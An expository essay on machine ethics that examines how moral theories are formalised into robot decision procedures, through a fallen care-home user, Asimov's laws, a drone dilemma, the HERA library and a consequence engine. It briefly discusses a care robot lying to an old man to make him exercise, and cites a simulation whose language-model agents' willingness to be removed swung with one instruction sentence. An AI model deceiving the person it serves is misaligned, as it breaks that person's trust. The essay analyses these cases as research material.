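# How Moral Theories Are Turned into Rules for Autonomous Robots

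## What a robot needs before it can follow a moral theory

The field of machine ethics studies how to make machines, including robots, behave acceptably towards people. It draws on moral philosophy, computer science and robotics, and much of its practical work is converting moral theories, which are accounts of what makes an action right, into procedures a robot can run. Such a procedure takes in sensor readings and has to return a movement, often within seconds. Philosophers wrote their theories for human readers, who apply them using common sense and a lifetime of practice, whereas a robot has only what its builders put in.

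People also use "robot ethics" to mean the ethics of designing robots, such as whether a machine with a camera belongs in someone's home, and the ethics of using them, such as whether a family may buy a care robot and then visit less often. Machine ethics deals with the ethics built into the machine, meaning whatever in its software determines what the robot does when a moral question arises. In practice these subjects overlap. *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents* (Calinescu, Cavalcanti and colleagues, 2026) points out that a camera threatens the privacy of the user and of any bystander. Yet a robot without one may be unable to notice that its user has fallen.

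### One fall, step by step

Calinescu and colleagues use the example of a prototype from the ALMI research project, a mobile robot with an arm. It is meant for a person living at home with mild cognitive and physical impairments. It helps her cook pasta and can call emergency support if it detects her lying on the floor. Suppose she has fallen and refuses the robot's offer to call someone.

The robot starts with sensing. Its camera delivers images and its microphone delivers sound, and nothing in either carries the label "fall" or "refusal".

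Next, in situation assessment, software turns the raw data into a description of what is going on. For ALMI, the description consists of predicates, which are statements that the software treats as true or false. One is "HumanOnFloor", an event that triggers a rule. Another is "humanAssents", a measure that the robot checks when a rule calls for it. Mistakes at this stage affect every later step, as do predicates that are too crude. Taken literally, "not humanAssents" is true both of a woman who says no and of a woman who has lost consciousness. The robot will treat the two alike unless the designers add a predicate to distinguish them.

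Then the robot needs a list of options. It could call, hold off, ask again or phone a neighbour. If nobody has given it a way to phone a neighbour, it cannot choose that option, however sensible it would be.

The ALMI robot chooses by applying a SLEEC rule with an exception clause. It must call emergency support within four minutes of finding a person on the floor, unless she does not assent, in which case it must not call within that time. The robot cannot detect the value at stake, her autonomy, so the rule uses her assent, which it can detect, as a proxy.

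The robot's final step is to act. *Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics* (Nallur, 2020) describes a standard control architecture in which a top layer generates goals ("deliver package"), a middle layer turns goals into tasks ("pick up object") and a bottom layer turns tasks into movements ("move arm up"). A choice to call or to wait has to pass through layers like these before the robot can carry it out. The robot then starts the loop again, since she may change her mind or stop answering.

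### Three theories and the same refusal

Consequentialists hold that whether an act is right depends only on consequences. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentialism* entry, classic utilitarianism, the best-known version, holds that an act is right if and only if it yields a greater balance of good over bad, summed over everyone, than any alternative open to the agent. The classic utilitarians counted pleasure as the only good and pain as the only bad, so for them the woman's "no" matters through its effects, such as her distress at being overruled. Consequentialists who count freedom as good in itself can also give weight to the refusal itself.

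Deontologists judge acts by duties and prohibitions, not by outcomes alone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontological Ethics* (2007) entry places such theories among those that guide choices by sorting them into the required, the forbidden and the permitted. A deontologist may hold that we must respect an adult's refusal of help even when overruling her would turn out better. The same deontologist probably also accepts a duty to help the injured, and the two duties conflict when an injured adult refuses help.

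The doctrine of double effect is narrower. Its defenders hold that a person may sometimes cause a grave harm as a side effect of pursuing a good end, but not as a means to that end. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect* entry gives causing a death as its standard example. The doctrine usually also requires that the act is permissible in itself, that the agent intends only the good effect, and that the good is in proportion to the harm. The distinction between side effects and means also applies to milder harms such as distress. If a robot upsets the woman by calling an ambulance, her distress is a side effect, but if it frightens her into agreeing, it uses her distress as a means.

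### Criterion and procedure

Nobody could load any of these views into the robot as they stand, because a criterion of rightness is different from a decision procedure, a distinction philosophers drew for human beings. *The Role(s) of Rules in Consequentialist Ethics* (Hooker 2020) defines a criterion of rightness as a complete account of the properties that make acts right. A decision procedure is a way of arriving at a choice; for a robot, it is a finite series of steps that takes a described situation and returns an action. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares the criterion to the laws of physics, which govern the flight of a golf ball even though golfers need not calculate forces before they swing. Most utilitarians, from Bentham onwards, have offered their principle as a criterion and have not expected anyone to work through it before every act.

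One might still hope that a computer could do what a golfer cannot. The obvious candidate is expected value. For each action *a*, multiply the value *v* of each possible outcome *o* by its probability *p*, and add up the results:

EV(*a*) = Σ *p*(*o* | *a*) × *v*(*o*)

In Hooker's illustration, an act with a 40 per cent chance of an outcome worth +5 and a 60 per cent chance of one worth −3 has an expected value of 2 − 1.8 = 0.2. The arithmetic is easy, but Hooker lists four inputs that people often lack: the full range of alternatives, the possible consequences of each, the values of those consequences, and their probabilities. The robot beside the fallen woman has too little information about all four. It would need to assign values to an unwanted ambulance and to an hour spent on a cold floor with a possible fracture, and she would have to lie there while it collected better information.

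Some of Hooker's other objections to case-by-case calculation are weaker when the agent is a machine. People miscalculate when hurried and bias their estimates in their own favour, whereas a computer adds correctly and need not have interests to protect. His point about trust seems to me to apply almost unchanged when viewed from the user's side. A woman who knew that her robot would overrule her whenever its calculations favoured doing so would have reason to keep it out of the house. Hooker reports that nearly all consequentialists therefore recommend a procedure consisting largely of rules, such as those against lying and promise-breaking, with an overriding rule for preventing disaster.

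A good procedure will sometimes select an act that the criterion counts as wrong. Hooker imagines an employee who follows the rule against lying and admits to leaving work early, when a lie would have gone undetected and spared everyone some friction. An act-consequentialist, who judges each act by its own consequences, must recommend the rule but condemn that act. Hooker also compares two procedures that each produce a thousand acts. The first yields 990 acts that are the best available and 10 disasters; the second yields a thousand acts that all fall slightly short of the best. The second may well do more good, but a robot builder who scores procedures by the percentage of correct verdicts would choose the first.

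Deontology is hard to convert into rules for a robot, even though a duty already has the form of an instruction. Tolmeijer, Kneer and colleagues (2020) point out in *Implementations in Machine Ethics* that every exception has to go into the rule, which makes it very long, and that rules conflict with one another. To follow "Respect her refusal", a robot also needs a test for whether a refusal counts when the speaker is confused or concussed, and the duty does not contain one. More generally, Fisher, List and colleagues note in *Engineering Moral Machines*, a report on a 2016 seminar, that economists and psychologists have a developed notion of bounded rationality (choosing sensibly with limited information and computing power), but nobody had worked out an equally developed "resource-bounded morality".

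### Where the ethics sits in the machine

Builders have handled these difficulties in different ways, and a scheme published by the philosopher James Moor in 2006 helps to classify the machines they have made. As Tolmeijer and colleagues present it, the scheme starts with machines that only have an ethical impact, such as an assembly-line robot that takes over somebody's job. An implicit ethical agent has no ethics written into its software, but its designers have made it safe and reliable, as with an aircraft autopilot. An explicit ethical agent uses ethical knowledge or reasoning to choose its actions, and an inspector could find the moral premises in its programming. A full ethical agent can make explicit ethical judgements and justify them. So far only humans qualify, partly because they have consciousness, free will and intentionality.

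The ALMI robot fits the scheme a little awkwardly. Its assent rule is explicit, because anyone can read it in the software. The people who wrote the rule did so out of respect for the woman's autonomy, but that reason isn't in the software. Fisher and colleagues ask whether a machine needs to get right only how to act, or also why. The "how" may be enough in situations the rule covers. But if the woman refuses help and then stops responding, the reason behind the rule bears on whether her refusal still holds.

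Allen, Smit and Wallach proposed the standard classification of methods for building ethics into robots in 2005. Top-down designers begin with a theory or a set of rules and translate it into software. Bottom-up designers begin with examples and let a learning system find the pattern. Hybrid designs combine the two.

With a top-down design, engineers can in principle prove mathematically that the reasoning does what they specified. But they need a specification first, and Fisher and colleagues concede that there is no complete formalisation of common-sense morality. A bottom-up design needs no finished theory. For the fallen woman, it would need a large collection of similar cases that people have already judged. Moral philosophers disagree about many of these cases, so the choice of theory falls to whoever labels the data. Training is also slow and prone to error, and the finished system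 may be unable to explain its choices. GenEth, a program by Michael and Susan Leigh Anderson, is a hybrid that derived general principles from ethicists' judgements of particular cases.

### Asimov's ranking

The most famous top-down design is the set of three laws that Isaac Asimov gave the robots in his fiction. The First Law forbids a robot to injure a person or, through inaction, let one come to harm. The Second requires it to obey human orders unless they conflict with the First. The Third requires it to protect itself unless that conflicts with either of the others. This ranking seems to settle every conflict between the laws.

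Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics fail in his story "Runaround" (1942). Two engineers on Mercury, Powell and Donovan, send a robot called Speedy to fetch selenium, which their station needs to keep out the heat. Donovan gives the order casually, so the Second Law, which requires obedience, has only a weak effect. The manufacturer has strengthened the Third Law, which requires self-protection, because Speedy is an expensive model. There is danger near the selenium pool, and as Speedy approaches, the pull towards self-protection grows until it equals the pull of the order. Speedy circles the pool at that distance, talking nonsense. Powell then walks out into the lethal heat, and the danger to his life triggers the First Law, which overrides the other two.

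Under a strict ranking the story could not happen, because obedience would override self-protection at any distance from the hazard. The deadlock arises because the fictional engineers implemented the ranking as forces that vary with the tone of an order and the nearness of a hazard. Their criterion was clear, and perhaps sound, but their procedure did not implement it correctly.

Applying the laws strictly would not make them work either. Fisher and colleagues ask what a machine should do if it must choose between preventing a grave harm to one person and a lesser harm to several. Both harms fall under the First Law, so ranking that law above the others does not settle the choice. The case of the fallen woman shows a different weakness. If doing nothing would let her come to harm, the First Law always overrides her refusal of help. Under the ALMI rule, the robot respects her refusal for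 the first four minutes. Nallur reports general agreement that the laws are unsuitable for real machines, although researchers have programmed a small humanoid robot with a version of them.

### What builders had managed by 2020

Two surveys from 2020 describe the state of the field. In one, Tolmeijer and colleagues found 49 papers describing 48 machines. They classed fifteen of the machines as deontological and nine as consequentialist. Two were particularist, meaning they assessed each case by its own features, without general principles. About a quarter combined theories. None relied purely on virtue ethics, in which actions are judged by the character they display. Two philosophers and a computer scientist did the classification, and after several rounds they still could not agree on four papers.

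Deontology's lead is weak evidence of its merits, because logical reasoning was the most common technique and rules are easy to express in logic. It is more telling that only 27 per cent of the machines processed their input automatically. In about three cases out of four, a person had to prepare the input by hand, in effect entering the facts that the woman was on the floor and had said no.

There was also no agreed way to check the results. Over half of the papers offered no evaluation or only an informal one, such as a few example scenarios. The rest were split about evenly between tests and formal proofs. A proof shows that a machine meets its specification, which helps only if the specification is right, and a test requires knowing the correct answers. Tolmeijer and colleagues considered taking those answers from public opinion, professional ethicists or the law. The public can be wrong,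 the experts disagree, and the law doesn't cover most everyday conduct. They added that the difficulty is easy to exaggerate, because in ordinary life people mostly agree about what is acceptable. They have a point, but ordinary situations can also be hard to judge, such as when an old woman refuses help after a fall.

Nallur similarly found no consensus on which theory to implement, which technique to use, or how to validate the outcome. Researchers mostly tested their programs on stock dilemmas, above all the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone diverts it towards one. They counted an implementation as a success if the program resolved the dilemma in the intended way. Of the ten implementations Nallur compared in detail, only three had been evaluated with users.

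Research then shifted towards reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from numerical rewards. Vishwanath, Dennis and Slavkovik (2024) reviewed this work in *Reinforcement Learning and Machine ethics* and found that most papers did not state which ethics they were implementing. The reviewers counted a paper as consequentialist if it did not explicitly encode rules or norms, so their consequentialist total partly reflects papers that named no theory. This default has some basis. *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (2025) notes that attaching rewards to outcomes already fits a consequentialist view. Methods for testing the agents had advanced less than methods for building them. Few teams shared a test setting, and they generally compared their agents with baselines that had no ethics, so it is still unclear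 whether one theory works better than another once implemented.

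## One dilemma judged by three formalised theories

A direct way to compare moral theories as robot software is to apply them to the same description of a case. In *Embedded ethics* (2018), Bonnemains, Saurel and Tessier of ONERA, the French aerospace research centre, did this with utilitarianism, deontology and the doctrine of double effect. They used a military case they had invented.

A drone is on its way to destroy an automated missile launcher that, according to intelligence reports, is targeting a highly strategic ammunition factory. Before the drone arrives, a missile is already heading for a supply shed with civilians nearby. The drone can block the missile with its own body, which saves the civilians but destroys the drone and leaves the launcher able to attack the factory. Or it can carry on and destroy the launcher, which saves the factory but lets the missile harm the civilians.

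Double effect, as Bonnemains and colleagues formalised it, forbids the drone to block the missile, although many people will find blocking it an easy choice because a drone is only a machine.

### From the scene to a set of facts

The model describes the world with facts, each of which has two opposite values. The drone dilemma needs four:

- *h*: the civilians are safe (¬*h*: they come to harm)
- *d*: the drone is intact (¬*d*: it is a wreck)
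- *o*: the drone has reached its goal, destroying the launcher (¬*o*: it has not)
- *s*: the factory is safe (¬*s*: it is under threat)

A state of the world is a row of such values, and the initial state *i* is [*h*, *d*, ¬*o*, *s*]. A decision leads to an event, and the event leads to a new state:

new state = Consequence(Event(*x*), *i*), for a decision *x*

If the drone blocks, the event is "missile destroys drone" and the new state is [*h*, ¬*d*, ¬*o*, ¬*s*]. If it pursues its goal, the event is "drone destroys launcher" and the new state is [¬*h*, *d*, *o*, *s*].

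Bonnemains and colleagues use the term "decision" where most earlier work used "action", because a machine can also decide to let something happen. This makes the model more general, but it no longer distinguishes causing harm from failing to prevent it. If the drone flies on and the enemy's missile harms the civilians, the outcome includes ¬*h*, just as it would if the drone had fired on them.

The designer then sorts the facts in each outcome into positive and negative ones. Write Pos(*x*) and Neg(*x*) for the two sets that follow from decision *x*:

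- Pos(block) = {*h*} and Neg(block) = {¬*d*, ¬*o*, ¬*s*}
- Pos(pursue) = {*d*, *o*, *s*} and Neg(pursue) = {¬*h*}

Each theory becomes a judgement function, which takes a decision and an initial state and returns "acceptable", "unacceptable" or "undetermined". The functions require the machine to have a complete list of its possible decisions and all their effects, which no real drone has.

### The utilitarian test

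Bonnemains and colleagues avoid the usual utilitarian sums, because they doubt that a number of lives and the price of a factory belong on one scale. Their test uses only a preference relation, ≻, between sets of facts. Decision *x* is better than decision *y* if and only if

Pos(*x*) ≻ Pos(*y*) and Neg(*x*) ≻ Neg(*y*)

Decision *x* is acceptable and *y* is unacceptable if *x* brings both the greater good and the lesser evil. If neither decision does both, the test returns "undetermined" for the pair.

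The test returns "undetermined" twice when applied to the drone without further information. The description includes no ranking of civilians against a factory, and the drone has no data on the number of civilians or the value of the factory.

To get an answer, the designers sort the facts into fields and rank the field of humans above the field of goods. The civilians' safety belongs to humans, and the other three facts belong to goods. Any good fact about humans therefore outranks any good fact about goods, and any loss of goods is preferable to any harm to humans, so {*h*} ≻ {*d*, *o*, *s*} and {¬*d*, ¬*o*, ¬*s*} ≻ {¬*h*}. Blocking is better in both comparisons, so it is acceptable and pursuing the launcher is unacceptable.

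The ranking of fields alone decided this result, and it is crude. It takes no account of size, as Bonnemains and colleagues concede, so a minor injury to one civilian outweighs the loss of any number of factories. The result also depends on how the designer classifies each fact. The factory counts as goods, although an army short of ammunition may lose soldiers. If the designer adds a fact for the soldiers' safety, which blocking puts at risk, there are humans on both sides, neither decision beats the other on both counts, and the test returns "undetermined" again.

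### The deontological test

The deontological function looks at the decision alone and ignores its outcome. Every decision has a nature, which is good, neutral or bad, in that order of preference:

*x* is acceptable if Nature(*x*) ≥ neutral, and unacceptable otherwise

For the drone, the designers assume that both decisions are good, so both are acceptable. There is no derivation to check, because all of the theory's moral content is in the function Nature, which the designers fill in by hand. Bonnemains and colleagues admit that this is hard. Their example is that people judge reporting a criminal to the authorities differently from reporting someone in 1945. They also ask whether a machine that witnesses a lie does something bad by keeping quiet.

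A deontologist could reasonably object to calling "pursue goal" good when it means flying past people in danger. If the designers had called it bad, the deontological test would have rejected it, as the utilitarian test did.

### The double-effect test

Double effect combines parts of both theories and adds causation. A decision *x* is acceptable if it meets three conditions:

1. Deontological rule: Nature(*x*) ≥ neutral.
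2. Collateral damage rule: no *n* in Neg(*x*) and *p* in Pos(*x*) are such that *n* ⊢ F*p*.
3. Proportionality rule: Neg(*x*) ⊑ Pos(*x*).

In the notation *n* ⊢ F*p*, the operator F, "finally", comes from temporal logic. The formula means that if *n* occurs, *p* will follow at some point in every possible future, and the model uses it to express that *n* is a means to *p*. The model cannot represent the doctrine's condition on intentions, so Bonnemains and colleagues assume that the machine never wants anything bad to happen.

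A single fact *n* is proportional to a single fact *p* if *n* matters less than *p* or about as much. *n* can be proportional to *p* without *p* being proportional to *n*. For example, it is proportional to strike someone who is trying to kill you, but not to try to kill someone who has struck you.

A variant of the trolley problem, in which the only way to save the five is to push a fat man off a bridge into the trolley's path, shows how the collateral damage rule works. Bonnemains, Saurel and Tessier compared it with the ordinary case in *How ethical frameworks answer to ethical dilemmas*, using an earlier version of the model. Throwing the switch passes the test, because the one death contributes nothing to the rescue. Pushing the man fails, because the designers count his death as the means of stopping the trolley. Doing nothing also fails, because five deaths are out of proportion to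 one life saved, so the bystander on the bridge has no acceptable decision.

In the drone's case, blocking satisfies the deontological rule, since the designers have called it good. It also satisfies the proportionality rule, because they assume that the loss of the drone, the failure of the mission and the threat to the factory are each proportional to saving the civilians. But it breaks the collateral damage rule, because a negative fact is the means to a positive one. In the model, the destruction of the drone keeps the civilians safe (¬*d* ⊢ F*h*), so blocking is unacceptable.

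Pursuing the launcher also satisfies the deontological rule. It satisfies the collateral damage rule because the harm to the civilians does not help the drone, the mission or the factory. The drone would still destroy the launcher if the shed stood in an empty field. The remaining test is proportionality, and its verdict depends on how the software compares sets of facts.

| Decision | Utilitarian, no ranking | Utilitarian, humans above goods | Deontological | Double effect |
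|---|---|---|---|---|
| Block the missile | undetermined | acceptable | acceptable | unacceptable |
| Pursue the launcher | undetermined | unacceptable | acceptable | acceptable or unacceptable, depending on how sets are compared |

### Each-for-one and one-for-each

The designers have specified which single facts are proportional to which, but the rule compares a set of negative facts with a set of positive ones. The software therefore needs an aggregation criterion, which extends proportionality from single facts to sets. Bonnemains and colleagues offer two such criteria.

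- Each-for-one: for every negative fact there is some positive fact to which it is proportional.
- One-for-each: for every positive fact there is some negative fact that is proportional to it.

For pursuing the launcher, the sets are {¬*h*} and {*d*, *o*, *s*}. The designers assume that harm to the civilians is proportional to saving the strategic factory, but not to saving the drone. Each-for-one requires the single harm to have a proportional benefit. Saving the factory meets this requirement, so pursuing is acceptable. One-for-each requires every benefit to have a harm proportional to it. The drone's survival has none, so pursuing is unacceptable.

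Under each-for-one, the only acceptable course is to let the civilians come to harm, while under one-for-each both courses are unacceptable, so the drone has no permitted decision.

One-for-each can accept an action that each-for-one rejects, so it is not simply the stricter criterion. The earlier paper, which calls each-for-one "democratic" and one-for-each "elitist", gives an example. Sam wants a candy and considers stealing it. He thinks the guilt he would feel is proportionate to the benefit of having the candy, but the punishment he would receive is too severe. Each-for-one rejects the theft because no benefit matches the punishment. One-for-each accepts it because the guilt matches the only benefit, the candy, and the punishment is ignored.

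Neither criterion captures what people ordinarily mean by proportion. Under one-for-each, a decision can become acceptable because its outcome gets worse. Suppose that pursuing the launcher also wastes a little fuel, a loss so small that it is proportional to every benefit. Each benefit then has a matching harm, so the test accepts the decision. An extra benefit can also make a decision unacceptable. One-for-each rejects pursuing the launcher, but would accept it if saving the factory were the only benefit. Each-for-one never adds harms together. If harm to one village is proportional to saving the factory, then so is harm to fifty villages, provided the designer lists them separately.

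The test also evaluates each decision in isolation. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, plausible accounts of double effect require agents to minimise the harm they foresee and to consider less harmful alternatives, and the philosopher Michael Walzer argued that they must accept extra risk or give up some benefit to do so. The model has no such condition, so it evaluates the pursuit of the launcher without comparing it with the drone's other option, protecting the civilians.

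### HERA and the calculation of means

In the drone dilemma, the designers assert that the wreck is a means to the rescue. *The HERA Approach To Morally Competent Robots* (Lindner, Bentzen and Nebel, 2017) presents HERA ("hybrid ethical reasoning agents"), a software library that calculates such relations. A HERA model lists the possible actions and their consequences, gives each a whole-number utility, records what the agent intends, and contains equations that state what makes each consequence true.

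The software can work out but-for causes from the equations. One thing is a but-for cause of another if both are true and setting the first to false in the model would make the second false. HERA's version of double effect has five conditions. The act itself must not be bad, the agent must intend no bad consequence and at least one good one, no bad consequence may be a but-for cause of a good one, and the utilities of the act's direct consequences must add up to more than zero.

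Lindner and colleagues applied formalised theories to a case in which a care robot falsely tells an unmotivated old man that the robot will go to the junkyard unless he exercises. He believes it, exercises and becomes healthier. The utilitarian principle permits the lie because his improved health is valued at +5 and his false belief at −1. The principle of double effect forbids it because he would not have exercised and become healthier without the false belief.

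In another of their cases, a boat will sink with four people aboard unless the crew throws the heaviest one into the sea. Double effect permits this because the heaviest person will drown either way, so throwing him overboard is not a but-for cause of his death. The calculation is correct, but by the same reasoning nobody ever causes the death of a person who is about to die anyway. Lindner and colleagues mention more elaborate definitions of causation but don't pursue them.

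HERA differs from the drone model in two further respects. Its utilitarian principle adds up numbers, so it can always rank the options, whereas Bonnemains and colleagues allow for "undetermined". This requires someone to assign a number to a false belief. The two also differ on a bystander who leaves the trolley switch alone. HERA's table of results lists the doctrine of double effect as not applicable, because refraining has no direct consequences in the model, while Bonnemains and colleagues' software, which formalises the same doctrine, rejects the choice as disproportionate. This difference matters because doing nothing is an option for a robot in almost any situation.

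The library runs on IMMANUEL, a humanoid robot that can state which condition an action breaks, such as that lying would use a bad means. Lindner and colleagues included several principles partly so that a robot could hesitate and ask a human when the principles gave different verdicts. The robot can also represent uncertainty about what people value by holding several models with different utilities, giving each a probability, and revising the probabilities when people praise or punish something. In their example, the robot starts out not knowing whether it is better to bake a cake or kill three people. After it sees one cake praised and one death punished, its confidence that killing is permissible under the utilitarian principle falls from 50 to 20 per cent. But an engineer still supplies the causal equations, and, as Nallur points out, the robot cannot change them when it meets new information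 or a new environment.

### Repairing the verdict on self-sacrifice

Bonnemains and colleagues were uneasy that their model of double effect forbids self-sacrifice. They ask whether people should expect a machine to sacrifice itself when a human life is at stake.

One repair is to limit the collateral damage rule to harm to persons, so that no negative fact *in the field of humans* may be a means to a positive fact. Everything bad about blocking the missile belongs to the field of goods, so blocking no longer violates this rule. It already satisfied the other two rules, so it becomes acceptable. The verdict on pursuing the launcher does not change, since the harm to the civilians was never a means. Blocking is now the only acceptable decision under one-for-each, as in the utilitarian test with its ranking, while both decisions are acceptable under each-for-one. Pushing the fat man remains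 unacceptable.

The amended rule suits the doctrine's focus on grave harms. A wrecked drone is a loss of property, and people routinely use up valuable things as means to an end. *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)* (Dennis and Fisher, 2024) describes a case that shows why some such limit is needed. A smart home running a re-implementation of HERA was supposed to evacuate people from a fire at night, and it had to turn the lights on so that they could see the way out. The designers had given the lights a utility of −1, for the electricity, and the people's safety +10. But the lights were a but-for cause of the people's escape, so a negative consequence was the means to a positive one. The software therefore classified the evacuation as impermissible, whereas the amended rule would permit it.

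The amended rule is still too strict in one respect. It forbids a surgeon to amputate a leg to save a patient, because the surgeon harms a person as a means to a good end. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, anyone who thinks double effect condemns such an amputation has misread it. The rule may also be too lax, depending on what the designer includes under "humans". If the designer does not count the old man's false belief as harm to a person, the rule allows the care robot to lie to him.

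Govindarajulu, Bringsjord and Peveler (2019) repair the doctrine differently in *On Quantified Modal Theorem Proving for Modeling Ethics*. Their amended version allows a bad effect as a means if the agent knows that the bad effects fall only on itself. They designed it for self-sacrifice, and it requires a logic in which a machine can have beliefs about itself as itself. It would permit the drone to block if the condition covers only the harm that serves as the means, which is the wreck. If the condition covers every bad effect, the drone still may not block, because the factory is then in danger too. The amendment does not help the smart home, because the residents pay for the electricity.

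The third possibility is to leave the doctrine alone and change the description of the case. Dennis and Fisher are inclined to do this with the smart home: the electricity would be a further consequence of the lights being on, and so no longer part of the chain that leads people out. The drone allows the same move. Suppose a designer writes these equations in HERA's style:

- drone wrecked := drone blocks
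- civilians safe := drone wrecked

Switch off the wreck, and the civilians are no longer safe, so the wreck is a means. But the designer could equally write:

- missile stopped := drone blocks
- drone wrecked := missile stopped
- civilians safe := missile stopped

In this version, the civilians would remain safe even if the drone were not wrecked, so the wreck is a side effect and the collateral damage rule does not forbid it. This version arguably represents the physics better, since a drone tough enough to survive the impact would protect the civilians just as well.

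However, strictly speaking, the fat man's body stops the trolley, not his death, so if we rewrite his case in the same way, his death is a side effect too. Philosophers call this the problem of closeness. Some harms are so close to the means that separating the two seems artificial, but nobody has found an agreed test for identifying those harms. The same problem affects the standard defence of human self-sacrifice. Defenders of double effect say that a soldier who throws himself on a grenade intends to shield his comrades and only foresees his own death. The philosopher Shelly Kagan replied that if somebody else shoved the soldier onto the grenade, we would certainly say that this person intended the harm.

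Of these repairs, the limit to harm to persons handles the examples here best. It distinguishes the drone case from the fat man case however finely an engineer divides the causal chain. It still needs a separate provision for the surgeon case, perhaps based on the patient's consent, and a model that represents who suffers each harm. HERA's original models did not represent the people affected, but *A Formalization of Kant's Second Formulation of the Categorical Imperative* (2018) extended the library with a test of whether an action treats a particular person as a means or as an end.

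### What the designer has to supply

The drone's designer has to make at least six choices before the drone can compute anything. Changing any one of them alone can change a verdict.

| The designer's choice | Setting in the drone dilemma | A different setting and its effect |
|---|---|---|
| Which facts count | Civilians, drone, goal, factory | Leave out the drone and the goal, and double effect accepts pursuing under one-for-each |
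| How facts rank | Humans above goods | With no ranking, the utilitarian test returns "undetermined" for both decisions |
| The nature of each act | Both good | If pursuing is bad, the deontological and double-effect tests both reject it |
| What is a means to what | The wreck is a means to the rescue | If the wreck is a side effect, double effect accepts blocking |
| What is proportional to what | Harm to the civilians is proportional to saving the factory | If it is not, double effect rejects pursuing under both criteria |
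| How to compare sets | Left open between two criteria | Each-for-one accepts pursuing, and one-for-each rejects it |

Bonnemains and colleagues discuss most of these choices and call them sources of subjectivity. They add that bias enters earlier, when people choose and calibrate the sensors and decide how to interpret the data. They defend the method by arguing that a formal model shows where the subjective choices are. This is a real but modest advantage, because anyone who disagrees with the verdict on the drone can find the line that produced it and argue about it.

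An AI agent built on a language model contains no such line. *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026) describes a simulation in which AI agents share a lake and vote on laws, one of which may remove the voting agent. The agents volunteered for their own removal 91 per cent of the time when the researchers added one sentence to the instructions, and 2.5 per cent when they added a different one.

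People can inspect a model's values and still miss what follows from them. Dennis and Fisher offer the smart home as evidence against some builders' hope that the people affected can read and approve a model's values, making the software correct by construction. Every line of the smart home's model looked like common sense, and they think many people would have approved it, especially people without practice in tracing the consequences of a set of rules. The designers themselves had not noticed that the cost of lighting would block the evacuation.

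### Whether dilemmas make good tests

LaCroix (2022), in *Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines*, argues that the common practice of using cases like this one to benchmark programs is a category mistake. A benchmark needs correct answers to score a program against, and a moral dilemma is designed to have none. Philosophers use dilemmas to provoke intuitions, vary the details until the intuitions change, and then look for an explanation of the change. Philippa Foot introduced the trolley problem in 1967 while writing about abortion, and chose trolleys because people have few settled opinions about them.

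LaCroix mainly criticises the Moral Machine experiment, an online game that collected nearly 40 million data points on whom a self-driving car should spare in an unavoidable crash. Some of the researchers later proposed automating such decisions by aggregating people's answers. A car that scored well would match average opinion, and LaCroix worries that its manufacturer could then advertise it as ethical. A sceptic about moral facts might answer that public acceptance is the best measure anyone will get. LaCroix accepts this but insists that researchers should then say they are measuring opinion.

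He also lists Bonnemains and colleagues among those who treat dilemmas as benchmarks, which seems unfair. The sentence he quotes from them recommends dilemmas as a starting point for design. They give no score and name no correct answer for the drone. They vary the ranking and the aggregation criterion and record which verdicts change, which is close to what LaCroix says dilemmas are for. The exercise showed that the doctrine assumes the bad means it forbids is something worse than a broken machine, which is easy to miss in the doctrine as philosophers state it.

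The objection has more force against the next step. Bonnemains and colleagues write that they refined their models by trying them on dilemmas, and a designer who adjusts a theory until it gives the desired answers is using the dilemmas as a benchmark without admitting it. The limit to harm to persons raises the same suspicion, since it appeals partly because it gives the answer most people probably want for the drone. It is more credible because it also fits the doctrine's traditional concern with grave harms and corrects the result in a case about electric lights that nobody had in mind.

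Bjørgen, Madsen and colleagues (2018), in *Cake, death, and trolleys*, defend dilemmas as benchmarks but agree that those from moral philosophy are less useful. They recommend two other kinds. The first is common-sense cases that are dilemmas only for a machine, such as choosing between baking someone a cake and killing them. The second is cases that arise only because a machine is in charge. In their example, a lorry's software can take control from the driver when there are people ahead, to prevent terrorists from using the lorry as a weapon, but robbers could then stop the lorry by standing in front of it. This case has no agreed answer either, but how the software decides, and what it takes into account, gives outsiders some evidence of the values in a system whose code they cannot read.

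LaCroix's objection largely does not apply to common-sense cases, because people agree on the answer. For example, nobody disputes that a smart home should evacuate its occupants in a fire, by day or by night. Dennis and Fisher tried to verify that their smart home would always do this, but the double-effect software failed to evacuate them at night.

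## Predicting and scoring the consequences of an action

For the drone and the smart home, a designer wrote down in advance what each decision would lead to. A robot that moves among people meets too many situations for that. It could instead simulate each possible next action to predict the consequences, and score the results. Winfield, Blum and Liu (2014), in *Towards an Ethical Robot*, built a robot that works this way and called the predicting part a consequence engine. In a talk, Winfield (2025) recalled realising that the technology was already common, because roboticists routinely test their software in a simulator before loading it into a real robot. Other researchers had already built a robot that simulated itself and its surroundings to avoid unsafe moves. Winfield and colleagues' robot also simulated whoever was nearby, to predict harm to them.

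### The consequence engine

Imagine a robot and a person near a hole in the ground, with the person walking towards it. The engine repeats four steps:

1. It takes the current positions and headings of the robot and the person.
2. For each action open to the robot, it simulates what would happen to both of them, assuming that the person carries on in a straight line.
3. It gives each a danger score, from 0 for safe to 10 for fatal.
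4. It applies a rule to the scores and passes the surviving actions to the robot's ordinary controller.

Winfield and colleagues illustrate this with four actions:

| Robot's action | Danger to robot | Danger to human | Predicted result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ahead left | 0 | 10 | The human falls into the hole |
| Ahead | 10 | 10 | Both fall into the hole |
| Ahead right | 4 | 4 | The robot bumps into the human before she reaches the hole |
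| Stand still | 0 | 10 | The human falls into the hole |

If the human is equally safe whatever the robot does, the rule allows the actions that are safe for the robot. Otherwise, it allows only the actions that are least dangerous for the human. In this example, the human's scores differ between actions, so the rule allows only "ahead right".

Adding the two scores would also select "ahead right", with a total of 8 against 10 for the next best action. But if the collision scored 7 instead of 4 for the robot, the sum would favour standing still, with a total of 10 against 11. The rule would still send the robot into the collision, because it gives the human absolute priority.

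Taken literally, the rule can also let the robot harm itself needlessly. Suppose the person is standing safely to one side, and the robot can hurt her only by turning right. Her scores again differ between actions, so the robot may take any action that leaves her unharmed, including driving into the hole. The rule needs another clause that selects the safest of those actions for the robot.

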